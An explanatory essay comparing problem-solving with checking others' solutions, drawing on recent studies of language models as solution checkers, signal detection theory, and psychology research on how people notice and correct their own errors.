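# Detecting flaws in another agent's solution, as distinct from solving the problem

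## Solving a problem and checking a presented solution

Checking a solution means judging whether finished work is sound. Teachers do it when they mark homework, referees when they read a proof, and programmers when they review a colleague's code. Researchers have also begun to use language models (programs that write by predicting how a text continues) as checkers, and organisations increasingly have one model check what another has written. Checking overlaps with solving, and good solvers tend to be good checkers, but a person can do one well and the other badly. Someone who could never design a bridge may still notice that the designer forgot about wind, and a strong mathematician may miss a flaw in an argument because its conclusion happens to be true. Psychologists have long asked how much the two abilities differ, and their experiments on how people notice mistakes go back to the 1960s.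 Machine learning researchers took up the question recently.

### The tasks

Production is solving a problem from scratch, and evaluation is judging whether a given solution is sound. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using mathematics problems. Human and artificial participants either solved a problem or graded a solution from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a flawless solution or below 3 for a flawed one. The production-evaluation gap is the difference between a solver's accuracy in production and in evaluation.

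Evaluation can stop at detection, localisation or correction. Detection is judging that a solution contains a flaw, without necessarily knowing where. Localisation is naming the first wrong step, and correction is replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one. An old arithmetic trick can detect a mistake in 47 × 32 = 1,514 without redoing the multiplication. Adding the digits of each number until one digit remains reduces 47 to 2, 32 to 5 and 1,514 to 2. Two times five is ten, which reduces to 1 rather than 2, so the calculation contains a mistake. The trick doesn't show where the mistake is or what the right product is (1,504). It also misses many mistakes, such as swapping two digits of the right product to get 1,540, because changing the order of the digits doesn't change their sum.

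Finding the faulty step in a solution is much harder than detecting that the solution contains an error, even for experts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Three leading language models wrote the solutions in numbered steps. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained it. Eight language models then read the full set without seeing the correct answers. On average, they scored 0.637 at detection, where guessing scores 0.5, and identified the exact step in 26% of the flawed solutions.

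Those figures depend on a choice about what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues define the first false step as the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. They don't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they do count any false claim made along the way. They give a plausible claim with an incomplete justification the benefit of the doubt. A stricter marker would call some of the same solutions flawed without misreading them.

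### What a checker needs

To detect a flaw, a checker has to understand what the solution claims, which can be difficult because solvers leave things out. For example, a pupil who writes "cancel the sixes" is relying on a general rule about fractions, and the checker has to reconstruct that rule before judging whether it holds.

The checker also needs evidence that does not come from the solution, such as their own calculation, a theorem, an answer key or the result of running the code. Without it, the checker can judge only how convincing the solution sounds, and wrong solutions can sound very convincing. Even to catch an internal contradiction, such as x = 3 on one line and x = 5 on another, the checker must know that x cannot have both values.

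The checker then has to compare the claim with the evidence and decide how large a mismatch justifies reporting a flaw. This threshold is the criterion. A checker may misread the solution, lack the necessary knowledge, never make the comparison, or notice something odd and let it pass. These failures look identical from outside because in each case the checker accepts a flawed solution.

### Three ways to check

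The most obvious way to check a solution is to solve the problem oneself and see whether the answers match. Sun and colleagues call this independent solving and contrast it with step tracing, in which the checker asks whether each step follows from what came before. The remaining method is to compare the solution with a reference solution that someone else has prepared.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by invalid reasoning. Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number preserves its value, but these sixes are only digits, which stand for 6 in 16 and 60 in 64. A checker who solves the problem independently divides both numbers by 16, gets 1/4 and accepts the solution. A checker who compares the final answer with an answer key also accepts it. A checker who examines each step rejects it, because no rule permits striking out a shared digit.

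The same move applied to 13/36 cancels the threes and gives 1/6, which is about 0.17, while the true value is about 0.36. The independent solver and the marker with the key both reject this solution, and the step tracer rejects it for the same reason as before. Only the step tracer treats the two solutions alike, which is surely correct, since they contain the same mistake.

How much this matters depends on how often flawed reasoning gives a correct answer. Cancelling digits rarely does. Leaving aside trivial cases and fractions turned upside down, it works for only four two-digit fractions, 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a teacher who marked only the answers would still catch the misconception after a few more questions. But some types of question make lucky answers more likely. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied how well language models spot misconceptions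 behind real pupils' correct answers on a mathematics platform. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the failures, and both were built so that the flawed method happens to give the right number.

Suppose a checker evaluates solutions only by solving each problem itself and comparing answers. Suppose also that it solves 90% of problems correctly, and that when it and the solution are both wrong, their answers match 30% of the time. It will object to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.7) = 97% of wrong answers. It will also object to 10% of sound solutions, because it got those problems wrong itself. It will object to 10% of lucky solutions, which reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, for the same reason. The checker therefore cannot tell lucky solutions from sound ones. Making it a better solver would not change this, because even a perfect solver using this method would accept every lucky solution.

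Step tracing has different weaknesses. Every step of a solution can be valid even though the solver misread the question, or proved a result only for even numbers when the question covered odd ones too. A tracer must therefore also check whether the steps together answer the question. False alarms also become more likely as solutions get longer. If a tracer wrongly objects to 2% of good steps, and its errors are independent, it will object to at least one step in about a third of correct twenty-step solutions. Yeadon and colleagues ran a version of their test that revealed one step at a time, and reported it separately partly because false alarms accumulate with length. Tracing also requires knowledge, because a checker who does not know a theorem cannot tell whether a step misstates it.

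A checker with a reference solution does not have to solve the problem, and can catch wrong conclusions very effectively. Of the 237 physics solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers and 24 had right answers with an error in the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical checker that only compared final answers with the key would score 0.888, well above any model's score for detection without the key, but would catch none of the 24. A benchmark that gives its checkers the answers may therefore be measuring something close to answer comparison.

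The reference answer also has to be right. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective. When they gave models a sound solution alongside a wrong answer labelled as correct, the rate at which models flagged the solution rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed an intermediate step where the researchers' labels showed no error. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a similar effect in the marking of physics answers. Models given a deliberately false solution sometimes awarded almost no marks to correct student work, although they could still rank answers by quality reasonably well.

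Actual checkers mix these methods, and it is hard to tell which one a checker is using. Sun and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of other models, and its labels agreed with human labels 74% of the time in a sample of 100 cases. The reasoning models they studied often solved the problem first, then accepted invalid reasoning because its answer matched their own.

### Hit rate, false alarm rate and criterion

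A checker can flag every flawed solution by objecting to everything, so its hit rate (the share of flawed solutions it flags) means little without its false alarm rate (the share of sound solutions it wrongly flags). DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the eight models in the physics study, came close to objecting to everything. It flagged 97% of the flawed solutions and 92% of the sound ones.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats acceptance as the positive verdict, so its true negative rate is the hit rate here, and one minus its true positive rate is the false alarm rate. The paper also counts any response with a correct final answer as correct. By that standard, 16/64 = 1/4 is a correct solution however the pupil reached it, and a checker who objected to the cancelled sixes would be raising a false alarm.

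Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from research on radar, combines the two rates in a useful way. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology where someone must tell two types of stimulus apart, and flawed and sound solutions fit that description. Imagine that every solution gives the checker some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed solutions give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some sound solutions look strange and some flawed ones look fine. The checker flags whatever exceeds its criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates, with H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm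 rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The quantity c gives the position of the criterion, which is halfway between the two groups when c is zero. The checker needs more evidence before objecting when c is positive, and less when it is negative.

Suppose two checkers each read 50 flawed and 50 sound solutions.

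| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Sound solutions flagged | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.75 − 0 = 1.75 |
| c | 0 | −0.88 |

B looks much better by hit rate, and A by overall accuracy. Their d′ values differ by only 0.07, which is too small to interpret because, with only fifty solutions of each kind, each value has a standard error of around 0.3. The two differ in their criterion. If A lowered its criterion enough to flag half of the sound solutions, its hit rate would rise to about 95%, and its results would be hard to distinguish from B's.

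Which criterion is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common flaws are. If both checkers review 1,000 solutions, 50 of them flawed, A catches 40 and wrongly flags 190, nearly five false alarms for each real catch. B catches 48 and wrongly flags 475, about ten for each. In practice, the best model that Imran and Bulathwela tested on pupils' work raised roughly four false alarms for every genuine detection, which they considered too many for it to screen a class unaided.

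In language models, sensitivity and criterion do not always move together. Dong and colleagues studied a different yes-or-no judgement, whether a situation calls for using a tool. On one benchmark, two models scored almost the same (0.65 and 0.64), although one seldom used the tool and the other used it in most cases. They also shifted a model's criterion, with no significant change in its sensitivity, by training it to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activity they had nudged.

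Models show a similar pattern when they judge flawed and sound work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The models could always see the customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of how the recommendation was made, from none to eight steps of claimed diligence. With longer accounts, the models still caught 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations, but some wrongly flagged more of the sound ones. The most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two of the five models barely changed.

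The criterion can also shift towards leniency. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check mathematical solutions after they had already checked and repaired an unrelated one. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions. The false alarm rate alone could not show whether the models had become more accurate or only more lenient, but the researchers also had a second set of solutions containing known errors. Using both sets, they found that the criterion had moved towards leniency, with no detectable gain in d′, although their test for d′ was only half as sensitive and could have missed a small gain. The leniency was no bad thing in this case, since 41 of the 50 false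 alarms they examined by hand were plainly wrong, but nobody had asked for it.

The formulas assume that the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal spread. This fits checking imperfectly, because flawed solutions range from a sign error to complete nonsense and may well vary more than sound ones. The formulas also break down at rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues applied, is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51. When hit rates are that close to 1, the value of d′ depends heavily on the correction.

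### Whether checking is easier than solving

There is a general argument that checking a solution should be easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means testing the primes up to 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues cite factoring as an example of this asymmetry, along with the less familiar example of dual certificates in optimisation. For instance, someone might propose x = 2 and y = 2, for a total of 10, as the way to make 3x + 2y as large as possible when x + y can be at most 4 and x at most 2. Doubling the first limit and adding the second shows that 3x + 2y can be at most 10, so no other choice does better. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate, and anyone who has them can confirm that the proposal is the best possible without searching for alternatives. Computer scientists use the name NP for the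 class of problems whose solutions come with short certificates that can be checked quickly.

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) uses examples like this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* to draw a conclusion about training AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that training requires many quick, reliable judgments of attempted answers.

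According to Wei, checking is not always easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following another person's data-processing code takes about as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that work done in advance can make checking easier, such as preparing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of tests for a program. Someone still has to solve the competition problems to make the key.

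A solution in ordinary language, with no key and no tests, is harder to check because it has no certificate. In the optimisation example, the two multipliers leave nothing for the reader to supply, but someone writing in prose skips steps that seem obvious and uses words loosely. To fill those gaps, the checker may have to redo a fair part of the original work. If a gap hides a mistake, a checker who fills it charitably repairs the solution without noticing. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing a proof in a formal language that a computer checks line by line, but then somebody has to translate the proof and make sure that the formal statement means what the original one did.

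The argument from certificates is also mostly about answers. It is trivial to check that 16/64 equals 1/4, since 16 × 4 = 64 × 1, but this check doesn't test whether cancelling the sixes was a valid way to get there. That hardly matters if the aim is to get a correct answer from a machine, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the pupil, or the machine, will get the next fraction right.

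Finally, the argument is about how much work checking requires, not how well a particular agent does it. An agent with a lot of practice at solving and little at checking could be worse at checking, even though checking is the easier job. Wei's law suggests a possible cause. If training rewards whatever is easy to verify, and final answers are easier to verify than arguments, training will reward models for reaching correct answers and do much less to improve their ability to judge how someone else reached one. Sun and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened, though they did not test the effect of training directly.

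### One's own errors and other people's

Researchers who classify mental abilities also separate noticing a mistake from fixing it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, divides cognition into ten faculties. One of them is metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it. The framework lists error monitoring, the ability to notice errors when they occur, under monitoring, and error correction, the ability to adjust actions or strategies to put errors right, under control. For error monitoring it cites a 2012 account by the psychologists Nick Yeung and Christopher Summerfield, who attribute the ability to people continuing to weigh evidence after they have made a choice.

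By this definition, metacognition concerns a system's own processes. Judging a stranger's proof seems to belong elsewhere, perhaps partly under reasoning and partly under social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues give it no entry of its own. The two tasks also draw on different evidence. People who have just made a choice can use their own hesitation and evidence that was still arriving as they acted, while someone checking another agent's solution has only what was written down. But the checker may not share the misconception that produced the mistake. A pupil who believes in cancelling digits can cancel the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, reread the work many times, and still not see that the method is wrong.

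## How people notice their own errors: Rabbitt to Yeung and Summerfield, 1966–2012

In 1966 the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began publishing experiments on what people do just after making a mistake. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) brought together the research that followed and separate work on how confident people are in their decisions. Most of the experiments use decisions that take about a second or less, such as which of two boxes is brighter. These tasks are very different from checking a proof, but they let researchers separately time the mistake, the start of its correction and the person's report of it.

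### Rabbitt's experiments

In *Errors and error correction in choice-response tasks*, Rabbitt (1966) had people respond to a continuous series of signals, choosing each time from either four or ten possible responses. Their wrong responses were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct ones, which suggests that they had answered too soon. The responses that corrected these errors were faster than normal by the same amount. This suggests that people did not begin the decision again from scratch, which should have taken at least as long as an ordinary response.

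*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes a ten-choice task in which Rabbitt found that people could correct all of their errors without feedback, and that an external cue did not speed up their corrections.

Later experiments by Rabbitt and others, which Yeung and Summerfield review, found that people detect fewer of their errors when the stimulus is very brief, presumably because there is less left to process after they answer. They also detect fewer when the next stimulus arrives soon after the response, and they respond to that stimulus more slowly if they have just made an error. Noticing a mistake and making the next decision therefore seem to compete for the same mental resources.

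But they do not compete for all of it. People pause after an error, and one explanation was that they are analysing what went wrong and can take in nothing new until they finish. Rabbitt and a colleague tested this in *What does a Man do after he Makes an Error?* (1977). Responses after an error were not slow when the new signal called for the response that the person should have made the time before. If people could not yet take in a new signal, they would have been slow whatever it was. The right response to the old signal was presumably still half-prepared.

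Rabbitt proposed that people notice their mistakes because they keep weighing evidence after they act. He compared a decision to a committee vote in which the chair announces a result before everyone has voted, and the remaining votes reverse it. Researchers call this continued weighing of evidence post-decision processing, and the most widely used model of quick decisions shows how it could work.

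### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose someone watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether it is moving left or right. Most of the dots jump about at random, so any single glimpse is unreliable. In the drift-diffusion model, the person adds up many glimpses and answers when the total is large enough. Yeung and Summerfield describe a rule that updates the total v at each sample, and it can be written as

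v(t + 1) = v(t) + δ + cW

Positive totals favour "right" and negative totals favour "left". The drift, δ, is the average evidence that each sample adds, and is larger when the motion is easier to see. W is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and c sets the size of the noise. The person answers "right" if the total reaches the upper bound, θ, and "left" if it reaches the lower bound, −θ.

A higher bound makes people slower and more accurate. If the total starts at zero and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the formulas that Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, give amount to

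share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−2δθ))

average decision time = (θ/δ) × tanh(δθ)

where δ is now the drift per second and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as δθ grows. With a drift of 1 and a bound of 1, people are right 88% of the time and take 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the bound raises accuracy to 98% but also raises the average time to 1.93 seconds.

The model has done well in experiments on perception, memory and economic choice. It also accounts for the distribution of reaction times, most of which are short, with a long tail of slow ones. But in its original form it stops when the total reaches a bound, so it cannot explain how people notice their mistakes.

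### Past the moment of choice

The table shows two invented trials in which the dots are moving right. The drift is 1 per sample, the noise is usually between −4 and 4, and the bounds are at 6 and −6.

| Sample | Noise, correct trial | Total, correct trial | Noise, mistaken trial | Total, mistaken trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
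| 4 | +2 | **7: answers "right"** | −4 | **−6: answers "left"** |
| 5 | −1 | 7 | +1 | −4 |
| 6 | +1 | 9 | +2 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 9 | +3 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | −1 | 4 |
| 10 | +1 | 12 | +1 | 6 |

In the mistaken trial, a run of bad luck outweighs the drift and carries the total down to −6. The drift continues after the bad luck ends, so the total climbs back through zero and eventually reaches the bound for the right answer. In the correct trial, the same drift carries the total further from zero, so the person has no reason to reconsider.

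Theorists disagree about which event in the mistaken trial alerts the person to the error. In the proposals Yeung and Summerfield describe, it could be the total crossing back over the bound that triggered the answer, which happens here at sample 5, or reaching a separate "change-of-mind" bound, which would happen at sample 8 if that bound were at 3. It could also be the total reaching the opposite bound, at sample 10, or the period of conflict in between, when neither answer has clear support. In a different type of theory, the signal is a mismatch between two decision processes running in parallel, such as recognising the stimulus and selecting the response. All of these proposals rely on processing that continues after the choice.

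The model also helps explain why people are sure about some mistakes and not others. People can err because the evidence is poor (a low drift) or because they are in a hurry (a low bound). The formulas above give the same accuracy for an easy task done hastily and a hard task done patiently, but the errors unfold very differently.

| | Easy task, hurried | Hard task, patient |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per second | 2 | 0.5 |
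| Bound | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 88% | 88% |
| Average decision time | 0.19 s | 3.05 s |
| Average time for the total to return to zero after an error | 0.25 s | 4 s |

The last row is the bound divided by the drift, and assumes that evidence keeps arriving. The evidence reverses almost at once after a hasty error, but takes seconds to do so after a patient error on a hard task, and the stimulus may be gone by then. This fits a difference that Yeung and Summerfield point out between experiments on error monitoring and experiments on confidence. Error-monitoring experiments mostly use easy tasks under time pressure, and people nearly always know whether they were right. Confidence experiments mostly use hard tasks, and people are often unsure but rarely certain that they made a mistake.

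### Changes of mind

Resulaj and colleagues observed people reversing a decision partway through a movement. Three participants held the handle of a robotic arm, watched moving dots, and reported the dots' direction by moving the handle to a target 20 centimetres away on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so participants saw nothing new during the movement. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it started towards one target and then curved round to the other. These changes corrected errors more often than they introduced them, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

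People could improve on their first choice because they saw the last of the evidence too late for it to affect that choice. Recordings from monkeys suggest that visual evidence takes around 200 milliseconds to begin influencing a decision, and that about another 80 milliseconds pass between the decision and the movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated the total delay for their participants at 300 to 400 milliseconds. The dots shown in the last third of a second before the hand began to move had therefore played no part in the initial decision, but the brain was still processing them.

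This explanation could be tested because many of the dots moved at random, so each display favoured one direction slightly more at some moments than at others. Across all trials, chance fluctuations early in the display tended to favour the direction the person chose first, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds made little difference. On trials with a change of mind, these late fluctuations favoured the direction the person switched to. This pattern would be unlikely if people were only reconsidering evidence they had already used, or correcting a slip of the hand.

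In the model that fitted best, people reversed a decision only if the total crossed zero and went some way beyond it before a deadline, so a slight preference for the alternative was not enough. If they had simply gone with whichever direction all the evidence favoured in the end, they would have changed their minds more often than the researchers saw, and always late in the movement. The researchers suggest that people needed the extra evidence because changing course takes effort, especially late in the movement. Corrections were most common when the motion was moderately strong, because weak motion seldom supplied enough late evidence to reverse a decision and strong motion produced few errors to correct.

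The sample was only three people, but each did 1,500 trials and all three showed the pattern. Resulaj and colleagues say their model does not cover reversals that happen because someone forgot which response goes with which stimulus, remembered a relevant fact, or decided to apply a different standard. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people doing a motion task also changed their minds when no new evidence was available after the first decision. Most of these changes followed slow first responses, which suggests a different mechanism from the correction of hasty errors. These slower reversals may be more relevant than the quick ones to how people check longer pieces of work.

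### When people form their confidence

A change of mind is all or nothing, but people can also say that they are 70% sure. The simple drift-diffusion model has trouble explaining this graded confidence. Every "right" answer comes when the total reaches the same bound, so if confidence were just the total at that moment, people would be equally confident in every answer. Confidence cannot simply be the drift either, because someone who could read the drift directly would already know the answer and would not need to collect samples.

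Yeung and Summerfield divide accounts of confidence into two types. Decisional accounts hold that confidence depends only on the evidence available when the person chooses, perhaps on a combination of its quality and quantity. Post-decisional accounts hold that confidence also depends on what happens after the choice.

Two experiments on animals seemed to favour decisional accounts. In one, Kiani and Shadlen trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and sometimes offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The monkeys tended to take it when the motion was weak. Some neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, fire faster as evidence builds up for one option and more slowly as it builds up for the other. When the monkeys took the certain reward, these neurons fired at a rate about halfway between the two. In the other experiment, Kepecs and colleagues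 recorded from neurons at the front of the brain in rats that were telling smells apart. After a rat chose, but before it found out whether it had won a reward, these neurons responded differently depending on whether the choice was right. Kepecs and colleagues explained this with a race model, in which evidence for each option adds up separately until one total reaches a threshold. Confidence is the difference between the two totals at that point.

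Yeung and Summerfield raise two objections to decisional accounts. The first is that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the difficulty is the same. The drift and the bound do not differ between those trials, so no combination of them can explain this. The objection is strong against a model with one total but weaker against a race, where the loser may be closer behind when the wrong option wins. The second is that people change their minds, so at least on those trials, something after the choice must have affected their judgement. The monkey data also hint at this, because neural activity between the end of the dots and the eye movement independently influenced whether the monkey took the safe reward.

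In 2010, the psychologists Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer had proposed a post-decisional model called two-stage dynamic signal detection. The first stage is the ordinary drift-diffusion process. In the second, evidence keeps accumulating until the person has to state their confidence, which depends on the total at that point. If an experimenter asked for a confidence rating at sample 7 of the trials in the table, the total would be 10 in the correct trial and 0 in the mistaken one. The person would be very sure of the correct answer and have no idea whether the mistaken one was right. The model therefore explains why confidence is higher after correct answers. It also gives a range of confidence values, whereas a change-of-mind bound gives only a yes or a no.

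One weakness of the post-decisional account is that the brain needs somewhere to keep the evidence. The activity of those parietal neurons drops sharply once the eyes have moved, so they may not be able to hold the total for a later rating. Even so, Yeung and Summerfield expected the post-decisional account to prove correct. *Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiments have since given robust support to the idea that later evidence contributes to confidence, but that other work suggests people already form their confidence while they make the decision.

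### Correcting an error without noticing it

In all the drift-diffusion versions, a person detects an error when the evidence for the other answer, the right one, becomes strong enough. Detection would then be a by-product of correction, and the two should always occur together.

Yeung and Summerfield report that a correction can follow an error by as little as 10 to 20 milliseconds. If about 80 milliseconds pass between a decision and a movement, as in the dots experiment, the brain must have launched such a correction before the wrong movement began, so the person cannot have noticed the error and then decided to fix it. Some people also make corrections after an experimenter has told them not to.

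Deliberately reporting an error, for example by pressing a special key, is much slower. It is voluntary, is disrupted more by distracting tasks, and declines more with age. Harty, Murphy and colleagues, in *Parsing the neural signatures of reduced error detection in older age*, compared people aged 18 to 35 with people aged 65 to 88 on a task where they had to respond to some signals but not others. The older group did the task just as accurately but reported substantially fewer of their errors, and their reports were slower and more variable.

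People can correct an error without noticing it. In the antisaccade task, a target appears on one side and the person has to look the other way. Eyes are drawn to new things, so people often glance at the target by mistake first. In a 2001 experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues that Yeung and Summerfield describe, participants corrected all of these errors but noticed only half of them.

A correction is poor evidence that someone knows they made a mistake. Yeung and Summerfield conclude that some further step must come between the rapid correction and awareness of the error. These experiments reveal little about detection without correction, because with only two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the other.

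### Two signals in the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two changes in voltage after an error. Many experiments that measure these changes use the flanker task, in which people identify the middle letter of a group such as SHS as quickly as they can and try to ignore the letters on either side. Even under modest time pressure, people can get more than 20% of the groups wrong when the outer letters conflict with the middle one.

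The error-related negativity, or ERN, is a dip in voltage that appears over the front and middle of the head within 100 milliseconds of a wrong response. It comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The error positivity, or Pe, is a rise in voltage farther back on the head that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the response.

Yeung and Summerfield argue that the ERN tracks the process that corrects an error and that the Pe tracks awareness of the error. The ERN begins at about the same time as the muscle activity that starts the correction, and its size varies with how fast and how likely the correction is. The size of the Pe does not depend on the strength of the correction, as long as people detect the same share of their errors. In the antisaccade experiment, the ERN was equally large whether or not people noticed the error, but the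 Pe appeared reliably only when they did.

Both signals are usually larger after errors that people notice, so separating them takes a carefully chosen task. Some researchers think the ERN reflects conflict between two responses, while others think it is a learning signal. In support of the learning theory, Holroyd and Coles found that the ERN at first follows the feedback that tells people they were wrong, but follows the wrong response itself once they have learned which response goes with which stimulus. People evidently need to learn the right response before they can detect an error without feedback.

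### Deciding to report an error

If people become aware of an error gradually, as evidence builds up, then reporting it is a decision that should depend on how much evidence they require. Steinhauser and Yeung (2010), in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, tested this by changing the penalty people faced for being wrong about their own mistakes.

Sixteen participants saw two boxes filled with random black and white dots for 160 milliseconds and pressed a key to say which was brighter. Half a second after they answered, the word "error?" appeared, and they had one second to press the space bar if they thought they had been wrong. They earned 2 pence for each correct judgement of their own answer. In one condition, failing to report an error cost 10 pence and reporting one they had not made cost 2 pence. The other condition reversed these penalties.

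To earn as much as possible under these payments, someone should report an error in the first condition whenever the chance of having made one is above 25%, because missing a real error is so expensive. In the second condition, they should report one only when the chance is above 75%.

| | Missed errors cost more | False alarms cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 82.1% | 43.3% |
| False alarm rate | 21.0% | 4.6% |
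| Criterion, c | −0.07 | 1.02 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.82 | 1.66 |
| Pe after reported errors, in microvolts | 1.43 | 4.64 |

The hit and false alarm rates here describe people's reports on their own answers, and the values of c and d′ are averages over the participants. The payments nearly halved the hit rate. Most of the change came from a shift in the criterion, since the difference in d′ was small and not statistically significant. The participants did the brightness task about equally well in both conditions, with error rates of 35.0% and 31.9%.

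The Pe helped to show what happens between giving an answer and reporting it as an error. Reported errors had a much larger Pe when false alarms were heavily penalised. This is what one would expect if the Pe reflects the strength of the evidence for an error, because the penalty leads people to adopt a stricter criterion and report only the strongest cases. In the same way, members of a club for people over 190 centimetres will be taller on average than members of a club for people over 170. If the Pe marked the verdict "that was an error", it should have been the same size after every reported error, and larger overall in the condition where people reported more errors.

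When Steinhauser and Yeung included the errors that people failed to report, the Pe was still larger in the strict condition (2.46 microvolts against 0.97), although this account implies that the overall strength of the evidence should have been about the same in both conditions. The difference for reported errors alone was significantly larger, however, so a general rise in the Pe cannot fully explain it. The participants whose Pe changed most also tended to change their criterion most, with a correlation of 0.64.

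The researchers then trained a program to tell errors from correct answers using brain activity at the time of the Pe. Without further training, its output also weakly predicted whether a participant would report a given error, scoring 0.62 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This brain activity came before participants saw the word "error?", so the evidence was already there when they had to decide.

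The ERN did not change with the payments, but it was larger for errors that people reported than for those they missed, unlike in the antisaccade task. Steinhauser and Yeung point to a difference between the tasks. When the stimulus is hard to see, a person who gets little evidence of the right answer will have both a weak urge to correct the error and a weak sense of having made one. In the antisaccade task the right direction is obvious, so even unnoticed errors can produce a strong correction. Correction is therefore much more closely tied to detection in some tasks than in others.

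The share of errors that people report depends on their criterion for reporting as well as on their awareness, and this applies to the claim that people notice half of their antisaccade errors. In the experiment, sixteen students reported 43% of their errors under one set of payments and 82% under another, though their ability to tell their errors from their correct answers changed little. Some "unnoticed" errors may be ones that people half-suspected but did not think worth reporting. The difference between correction and detection remains, since people made the corrections without having to meet any such criterion, but no single number can describe how many of their errors people notice.

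Later work has mostly supported this reading of the Pe but also complicated it. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that it reflects the accumulation of evidence after a decision. But Löschner and Steinhauser (2025), in *Right but Still Lousy*, found a Pe after some correct responses. People had to get every stage of their task right to succeed, so they could answer the last stage correctly and still fail. A program trained to recognise the Pe after these correct responses could also recognise the Pe after ordinary errors. The signal seems to reflect a person's inference that things have gone badly, which usually, but not always, means that the last response was wrong.

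### Detection depends on the system that made the decision

Yeung and Summerfield conclude that detecting an error is partly separate from correcting it, and that theories of confidence need to allow for this. If confidence were only the running total of evidence, a person whose total had swung far enough to trigger a correction would always detect the error. But they also conclude that detection relies on the system that made the decision. The evidence comes from the same stimulus and passes through the same process, and people notice fewer errors when something interrupts that process.

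That dependence limits which errors people can catch. In the drift-diffusion model, mistakes come from noise, and further evidence tends to correct them because the drift still points towards the right answer. But if a person has misunderstood the task, like the pupil who believes in cancelling digits, the drift itself points towards the wrong answer, and further processing makes them more confident in the mistake.

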